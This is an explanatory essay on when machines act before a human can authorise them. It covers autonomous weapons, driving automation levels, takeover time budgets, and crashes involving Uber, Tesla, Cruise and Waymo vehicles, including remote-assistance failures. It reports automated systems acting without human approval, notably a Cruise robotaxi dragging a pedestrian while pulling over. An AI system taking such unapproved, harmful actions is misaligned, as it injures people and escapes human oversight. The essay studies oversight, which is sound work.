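# Machines that act before a human can authorise them: self-driving vehicles, military drones and automated cyberattacks

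## What counts as acting without timely human authorisation?

A modern car can brake by itself when its sensors detect an obstacle. Some military drones can pick out a target within an area and fly into it. A computer program can search a network for a weakness, break in and copy files while the person who started it is asleep. Nobody approves the particular act beforehand in any of these cases, yet far more people object to the strike than to the braking. The word "autonomous" covers all three, so it does little to distinguish them. It is more useful to ask whether a person gave timely authorisation, which means approving the action with enough information and early enough to prevent or change it.

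### Three points at which a person can authorise

A person can authorise a machine's action in advance, by setting its goal, the area it works in and the limits it must keep to. A person can also approve the particular act when it is due, while the machine waits. Once the action has begun, a person may still be able to stop or reverse it, but that is more of a veto than an authorisation, and how useful it is depends on how much the machine has already done. A driver can speed up again after a needless stop, but nobody can reverse an explosion, and a network administrator who locks an intruder out cannot call back files that have already left the network.

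People authorise a naval mine's attacks in advance, without approving the sinking of any particular ship. According to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*, human programmers define the acoustic signatures that trigger a mine, and once the mine is in the water, it selects and engages ships with no operator. The article calls such weapons two-thirds autonomous because they select and engage targets but do not define what to attack. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* distinguishes the "policy loop", where people write the rules that the weapon mechanically follows, from the "firing loop", which covers the shot itself.

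Accounts of recent drone attacks differ in the same way. In the opinion piece *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, and calls it lethal targeting without human intervention. The drone maker says in the same article that people selected the area and launched the drones, and AI identified the targets inside it. Both descriptions can be true, because the first is about the strike and the second is about the launch.

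When a machine is said to have "acted alone", people had nearly always authorised it in advance but did not approve the action at the moment it happened. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons interviewed by the Future of Life Institute, dismisses the idea of a plane that spontaneously goes to war, because humans will always decide to use these systems. The exception is a machine that goes beyond the goal, area or limits that people set for it, since nobody authorised that particular act in advance either.

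It is not very reassuring that a person switched a machine on, because someone switched on nearly every machine that later went wrong. Advance authorisation covers a class of acts, and the person who gives it may know little about the individual acts. The news outlet Anews notes that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will hit, or when or where.

### In, on and out of the loop

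"The loop" is the usual shorthand for the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no one can intervene in time.

Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on which action is meant, so saying "there is a human in the loop" conveys little unless the action is named. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, shows this with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. If the relevant process includes steering and the choice to switch the system on, the driver is in the loop. If it includes only the control of speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop. *Principles into Practice* makes the point with the AMRAAM,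 a radar-guided missile. The pilot is in the loop for the launch, because he or she identifies a hostile aircraft and fires. The missile then finds the aircraft with its own radar and calculates the intercept, and the pilot is out of the loop for that part.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to drop the term. His strongest complaint is that the label requires only that a person be present, so someone who isn't paying attention counts as much as someone who understands the decision.

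Pentagon policy has never required a human in the loop. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) criticises officials who keep telling worried audiences that the policy guarantees one.

Whether a human is "on" or "out of" the loop depends mostly on time. Reitinger, in *Warfare*, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area. A commander who can switch it off is nominally on the loop, but the switch can't prevent a shot fired before anyone can reach it. In a 2015 report cited by the Future of Life Institute, Human Rights Watch likewise counts a weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that humans are "effectively" out of the loop.

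### Who has to watch the road

The vocabulary for cars is more exact. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, sorts driving automation into six levels.

- At Levels 0 to 2 the driver must watch the road the whole time, even when the car steers and controls its own speed. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, puts it as "You drive, you monitor."
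- At Level 3 an automated driving system does all the driving under set conditions. The person need not watch the road, but must be ready to take over when the system issues a request.
- At Levels 4 and 5 nobody in the car has to watch or respond. Level 4 works only under set conditions, Level 5 wherever a typically skilled human could drive.

Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scheme because it intervenes for a moment and does not take over the driving, so a car that brakes by itself can still be Level 0. A Level 3 system disengages immediately when the user asks, but a Level 4 or 5 system may delay disengaging.

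The levels describe the role that the design gives a person, regardless of what that person does. In SAE International's example, a driver who neglects the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. At Level 3, the standard requires a request "within sufficient time" for the person to respond, but it doesn't give a number of seconds, so that figure has to come from another source.

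### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the moment a decision is needed and the moment it can no longer change the outcome. An authorisation is timely only if

**time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit + time to take effect ≤ time available**

If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and a hazard is 100 metres ahead, the time available is 100 ÷ 20 = 5 seconds. The outcome that matters is that the car stops before it reaches the hazard.

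Braking uses part of that time. If the car brakes hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 400 ÷ 16 = 25 metres. The stop takes 2.5 seconds, but at full speed the car would have covered those 25 metres in 1.25 seconds. Braking therefore uses 1.25 of the 5 seconds, which leaves 3.75 seconds for everything else.

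The times below for noticing, understanding and deciding are illustrative assumptions, as is the 0.2 seconds drivers take to move a foot to the pedal. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for the robotaxi company's US centres. The remote operator's transmission time is twice that, because the picture has to travel to the operator and the answer has to travel back.

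| Seconds | Attentive driver | Distracted driver | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice (assumed) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Understand (assumed) | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Decide (assumed) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Transmit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Take effect | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| **Total** | **2.75** | **5.25** | **8.55** |
| Against 5 seconds | 2.25 to spare | 0.25 too late | 3.55 too late |

The attentive driver stops with room to spare. The distracted driver starts braking 20 metres from the hazard, needs 25 metres to stop, and hits it at about 9 metres per second. That is much better than hitting it at 20 metres per second, so a late response can be useful even when it doesn't prevent the collision.

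*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how people take back control from an automated car. One earlier analysis it covers, of 520 takeover cases, found that drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, with study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These times are measured from the car's alert to the driver's first conscious steering or braking, so they don't include the braking itself. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) measured a similar time, 2.63 seconds, in people who knew what to expect.

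A driver who needs 2.72 seconds would stop in time in this example, with a second left over. But that figure is an average, and Liang and colleagues stress that a long tail of drivers need far more time. It also assumes an alert; without one, the driver first has to look up. If a wet road halves the deceleration, braking takes 2.5 seconds instead of 1.25, and even a driver who needs only 2.72 seconds would stop too late. Experimenters tend to allow more time than this example does. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), for example, gave its distracted participants 7 seconds at 100 km/h.

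The remote operator would be far too late, and network delay is only a small part of the reason. Without it, the total would still be 8.25 seconds. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 survey of seven US companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds where companies gave figures, and a worst case of 500 milliseconds, in which the example car travels 10 metres. The longer delay arises because the operator is not already watching. Waymo's remote staff do not monitor the vehicles continuously but answer requests from the driving system. An operator who was already watching and reacted as fast as the attentive driver would need about 3 seconds, including network delay and braking, and would be in time.

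People who design remote operation seem to take for granted that the car will brake before a human makes a decision. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a procedure, drawn from expert interviews, in which the vehicle notifies the operator while it is already carrying out a manoeuvre to reach a safe state. The operator typically takes over once the vehicle is at a standstill.

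### Three failures, and the cost of waiting

Authorisation can fail because no one asked, because the answer came too late, or because the person who approved could not judge.

When a mine sinks a ship, no one has been asked to authorise it. The same is true of emergency braking, so the absence of a request is not always a fault. In the example, the distracted driver and the remote operator answer too late. An approver may also be unable to judge what they are approving. DiNapoli illustrates this with an image from the campaign group Article 36, of a person who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, with no other information. He finds something close to it in C-RAM, a US Army gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as just pressing the button that authorises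 the weapon.

Distinguishing these failures matters because they need different remedies. An approval step helps when no one was asked, but an answer that comes too late calls for an earlier warning or a machine that can safely wait. A person who cannot judge needs better information, training or a narrower question.

People can also respond in time without understanding the situation, so a fast response alone is not evidence that they exercised judgement. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) discusses a 2015 experiment in which drivers watching a video got either 4 or 6 seconds' warning of fog. The extra time made no significant difference, which suggests that the drivers reacted as soon as the alert came, without assessing the situation. The task did not require them to understand anything, so the result may not apply to harder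 decisions.

Waiting for approval can also do harm. If the car in the example waited for the remote operator's reply before braking, it would reach the hazard at full speed more than two seconds before the reply arrived. If it braked without asking after half a second, it would stop with 65 metres to spare. NHTSA says more generally that in some circumstances automated technologies may detect the threat of a crash and act faster than drivers.

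Soldiers make a similar argument. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told a Senate committee that some systems should move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, so that decisions could keep up with "the speed of relevance". But the philosopher Peter Asaro, whom DiNapoli also cites, holds that a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained and well-informed person has enough time to deliberate. It may be impossible to meet both demands when a mortar round is already in the air.

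Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve when drivers get somewhat more time than they need to respond, but worsen when the request comes much too early, partly because drivers can mistake it for a false alarm. Stopping to wait can also be risky. Several companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars are often designed to seek a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over, when they cannot reach a remote operator in time. His report points out that this assumes the car can get off the road safely without the operator's help.

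## Can a person behind the wheel step in when the software errs?

A driver who is watching the road can often correct a software error in time. But drivers pay less attention when the car seems to be driving well, and the software may alert them too late to act. Both problems occurred in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. It was the first death involving an autonomous test vehicle.

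### The Tempe crash, second by second

The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat as a backup, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but doesn't assign blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and cabin video. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

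| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; classed as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Class switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around | Looking down |
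| 1.2 | Classed as a bicycle, fully in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1.0 | Still holding back | Looks up at about this moment |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's tracking history. Without that history, it usually treated Herzberg as stationary. When a class lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would continue along the adjacent lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. It never classed her as a pedestrian, and Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, the software tracked her for about four seconds without predicting a collision.

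Uber had also designed the one-second delay, which applied when avoiding a crash needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a very abrupt application of the brakes. The software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. In Tempe, the braking that Uber allowed was already too weak to prevent the collision at the start of the delay and was still too weak at the end. The design also ruled out hard braking just to make a crash less severe.

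Uber switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing body, ran the scenario on a closed course, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal.

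### When could a human still have changed the outcome?

The car was leaving a curve until 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB thought even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg until then. At that point she was in plain view under the streetlights, 74 metres from the car. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped short of her by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds.

That cutoff looks cautious because it appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds that a stop takes, although a braking car takes longer to reach the same point than one at full speed. From 44 mph, with the braking that Tempe police judged possible on that road, the SUV needed about 21 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds at full speed. Full braking might have worked until little more than a second before impact, which is roughly when Vasquez looked up, so she had no time to react.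 The car also didn't have to stop to avoid hitting Herzberg. In the 17 simulated near misses, it slowed enough for her to walk clear.

The alert at 0.2 seconds was useless to anyone.

People at Uber had much longer to act. In autumn 2017 the company went from two employees per test car to one. It had cameras in the cabins, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. On her last trip she looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. Uber must have known about the problem, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them.

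Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports a dispute about what she was looking at. The authorities said she was streaming a television show on a phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing.

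### Why ten seconds?

A takeover request is a Level 3 system's signal for the driver to resume driving. UN Regulation 157 covers one kind of Level 3 system, automated lane keeping on roads without pedestrians or cyclists where a physical barrier separates opposing traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, but the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

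Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the software must issue a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over, as soon as it detects an unplanned problem such as missing lane markings. It keeps driving while it waits, and must escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request started. It then turns on its hazard lights and slows, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

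If the driver does not respond, the car must keep driving for at least ten seconds. The provision gives no reason for this number, but research from the period suggests a plausible one. One review of 17 studies concluded that ten seconds seemed adequate, and another concluded that less than seven was too little for a fully distracted driver. A shorter wait would also mean more cars stopping on motorways before their drivers had time to put down a phone and take over.

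A car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs another 160 or so to stop gently. No driver can count on that much warning of a load falling off a lorry, so the regulation requires the software to respond to imminent collisions itself, braking as hard as necessary without waiting for the driver. Uber's design in Tempe instead relied on the human in these emergencies, when there was the least time to react.

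For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request to take over must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand if the driver does not respond. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately.

The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and must have shown at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If those signs are missing, the car gives a warning, and within 15 seconds it issues a takeover request. Any film or game on the car's own displays shuts off when the request begins.

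### How long drivers take

The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds in the previous section comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), who pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. When an experiment had no takeover request, they measured the time from the hazard. Nearly all of the 520 data points are averages for groups of drivers, so individual times vary more than the published range suggests.

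Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which is a better guide to cause than comparing one laboratory with another.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Hands-free visual task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
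| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Audible request, compared with visual only | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |

Each of the last two rows is based on five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even though several experiments compared people in their twenties with people around seventy.

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain that drivers use the spare time to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position, so takeover time partly reflects how soon they chose to act. A short average takeover time is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because drivers respond fastest in urgent situations, and some of those responses involve dangerously hard braking or steering.

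Real drivers also probably take longer to respond than the average. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and most had participants take over more than once, which makes them faster. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide what time budget is safe, because crashes come from the slowest responses.

Newer work gives little reason to lower the average. The 2024 virtual-reality study described earlier found a similar average, even in people who knew what to expect.

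### When nobody asks the driver

Only 34 of the 520 averages came from experiments with no takeover request. That is little evidence about the cars people can buy, because most driving automation on sale, including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, is Level 2 and needs a driver who watches the road throughout. United Nations rules for this class, known as driver control assistance systems, also leave responsibility with the driver.

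The driver of a Level 2 car has to notice the software's errors unprompted. Software that doesn't recognise a red light won't warn the driver about it. A driver who sees the light must still work out whether the car will brake a little late or not at all, which leaves less time to react. Rather perversely, a Level 3 driver, whose car is more capable, normally gets at least ten seconds' warning before the car starts to stop, while a Level 2 driver may get none.

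The NTSB's Tempe report says humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Research in air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring supports this. People get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer, so a more reliable system can make its supervisor less attentive. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias. It had already cited inattention and overreliance on automation in two crashes of Level 2 cars, at Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

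NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2024 into what happens when Tesla's cameras cannot see properly, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the upgrade means NHTSA has enough information to suggest a real and significant safety problem. An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, but opening one does not establish a defect.

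Tesla's software is supposed to detect poor visibility and tell the driver to take over. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes nine incidents, including the death of a pedestrian, in an NHTSA analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either missed the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla updated the feature after the pedestrian's death, but further analysis indicated that the change would have affected only three of the nine incidents.

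In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into Teslas that run red lights or turn into oncoming lanes. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), it covered 2.88 million cars and started from 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The reports are under review and can't show how often the software errs per mile driven.

Human intervention does not guarantee safety either. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reports a fatal crash in which the driver had overridden the software. NHTSA is also investigating the crash.

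### Who answers for an inattentive driver?

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

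In August 2025 a Miami jury held McGee primarily responsible and Tesla partly responsible, and ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The defence law firm WSHB describes the verdict as the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

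Tesla argues that the driver knew his job and failed to do it. Its lawyers said in a statement quoted in Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million* that McGee had "admitted and accepted responsibility" from the first day. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, because the jury put most of the fault on the driver. The Chamber of Commerce adds that the verdict would require manufacturers to install safety features that are not standard in the industry.

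The case against Tesla was partly about what it had told drivers to expect. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that even the name Autopilot was misleading, because the system only assists the driver. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the judge's pre-trial opinion mentioned a 2016 Tesla video, later revealed to be staged, that described the person in the driver's seat as "only there for legal reasons". That description is hard to reconcile with a defence that relies on the driver's constant attention.

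NTSB investigators argue that if people predictably stop watching a system that rarely fails, its manufacturer can foresee their inattention and has to design for it. This would apply even to a carefully marketed car. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged and to alert them when they are not. Regulation 157 already requires something similar at Level 3, where the driver has less to do.

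Tesla's argument is strong as a claim about blame. McGee chose to reach for his phone, and in Tempe the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash. The investigators have better evidence on prevention, because telling people to pay attention does little to help them keep it up for hours while nothing goes wrong. The two positions are compatible, and the Miami jury in effect accepted both. The appeal could change how much a manufacturer has to pay for relying on vigilance that people are known to be bad at.

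## Whom does a driverless car ask when no one is driving?

When the driver's seat is empty, no one in it can respond to a takeover request. A Level 4 robotaxi is supposed to manage without a driver, but the companies that run such cars employ remote workers to help the software with scenes it cannot interpret. In remote assistance, a person gives the automated driving system information or advice but doesn't steer or brake.

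Since 2023, robotaxis on American streets have acted without requesting human guidance, followed wrong guidance and waited too long for a reply. In another case, no human could have replied in time.

### How a car asks for help

The software has to request help itself, because nobody is watching the car. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of what makes one of Aurora's driverless trucks request help. The request goes to an agent at a screen. Waymo wrote in a 2024 post, *Fleet response*, that its agents can see live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the software has detected, and can replay earlier footage.

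The agent's answer then becomes one more input to the software. A Waymo agent can confirm a fact, mark a lane as closed or suggest a path. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, told Senator Markey that its agents suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. The software still has to validate each answer, and can reject, adjust or delay it. The human therefore has little role beyond these unusual manoeuvres.

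A few remote staff can move a car as well as advise it. Tesla's remote staff can drive one at up to 10 mph, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports. At Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

If nobody answers, Aurora requires its trucks to carry out a safe manoeuvre by themselves, such as pulling off the freeway.

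In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That is enough only if most cars need no help most of the time. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all seven refused to disclose the figure. May Mobility argued that the companies' numbers aren't comparable and could mislead. That may be true, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether a car requests help once a month or several times a trip, or how often the agents' answers are wrong.

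### Pulling over with a person under the car

SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 system must be able to reach this condition without a human. The term sounds more reassuring than it should, because no type of stop is safest everywhere. Stopping in its lane may be harmless for a car on a quiet street but very dangerous on a motorway. Pulling over is usually better, but the car has to move to do it, often just after something has gone wrong.

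On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise described the misclassification in a recall report to NHTSA the next month and changed the software on 950 cars.

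No one had approved that manoeuvre, and it was not urgent. The car had already stopped, so it could have waited for a remote agent's answer, though asking would have helped only if a camera showed the agent where she was. Cruise's engineers had authorised pulling over in advance, as a general response to a collision. That is sensible after most collisions, which is probably why nobody had made the car check whether this one was an exception.

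California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The California State Assembly records that Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### A wrong answer in Austin

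On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children from the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. The NTSB's preliminary *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct what happened next.

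The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. After three other cars passed the bus, the Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and a car behind the Waymo did the same. Nobody was hurt.

The software had stopped correctly and sent the right question in time for an answer, but the human agent's reply made things worse. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent got it wrong. Markey's report raises the possibilities that the agent had no US driving licence or that a slow connection meant the agent saw an outdated picture. Neither seems likely. Waymo's staff without US licences work overseas, and this agent was in Michigan. A short network delay would not have mattered, because the bus had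 its arms out both before and after the reply. The agent may have been hurried, had a poor view of the signals, or simply made a mistake.

Every company told Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but in Austin the software followed it. This may be because a car can reject advice that conflicts with what its sensors detect, but refers a question to a human when its software cannot settle it from those sensors. The safeguard is therefore likely to be weakest on the questions that reach a human.

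Waymo had supposedly fixed an earlier problem with school buses, which had a different cause, the year before. An August 2025 software release changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. According to the company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. The filing doesn't mention any car asking a remote agent what to do. Waymo recorded the first case on 22 September, finished updating the fleet on 17 November, and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It linked 12 citations and no collisions to the fault.

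CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had counted 20 illegal passes by 1 December. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were boarding and leaving buses, and Waymo refused. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what should make a company suspend operations when it has documented proof that its software is breaking traffic rules. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. The district had no power to enforce its request, so the decision stayed with the company whose software was at fault.

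The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents, but at least one involved more than the software, because the agent answered "No".

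### Too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco and at one point left 130,000 customers without electricity. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes its cars' delays during the power cut to a backlog of requests for human confirmation. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes asked a human to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the slow replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

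Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 140 a minute. On an ordinary day, requests from different cars would arrive at different times and the agents would keep up easily. If 400 cars ask within the same minute, the last waits nearly three minutes, and by then some of the first cars may have reached another dark traffic light and asked again. A team large enough to handle unrelated problems can be far too small when one event gives every car the same problem.

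Each question was reasonable, and a person could presumably have answered it easily, but the answers came too late to keep traffic moving. A stationary car can block an ambulance. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It planned to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively".

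In practice, that means the cars send fewer requests to humans. The choice is defensible, given how many dark signals the cars crossed, but it means engineers decide in advance when a car may go without confirmation, instead of a person authorising it when the car reaches the junction. Koopman, who teaches computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, so the cars might need more help from humans but be unable to request it.

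### No time to ask

On 23 January 2026 a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California, and ran into the road from behind a tall SUV. A Waymo with nobody inside was approaching at 17 mph. It braked, hit her and stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), says that a remote agent in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the side of the road.

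No remote person could have prevented this. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the speed at impact as under 6 mph. A car braking hard on a dry road takes about 0.6 seconds to slow from 17 to 6 mph. The round trip to a US centre would use half of that time, leaving the agent 0.3 seconds to notice the girl, understand the danger and respond.

Waymo also says, based on its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company describes the model as peer-reviewed and has published research on drivers' response times since 2022, but no independent investigator has yet confirmed the result for this crash. If the estimate is right, the car did very well, because an impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

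But the comparison places the human in the "same situation", and a careful driver might have avoided it by going more slowly past a school at drop-off time. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph one. Over a given distance, hard braking removes a fixed amount from the square of a car's speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph removes 289 − 36 = 253. Stopping from 15 mph removes only 225, so a car travelling at that speed would have stopped before it reached her. This rough calculation assumes that the braking began at the same place and that the girl moved in the same way.

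NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car that struck the girl exercised appropriate caution, given the hour and the children nearby. The only human decision that could have protected her was the one Waymo's engineers had made long before about how fast its cars should pass a school.

### Closed freeways

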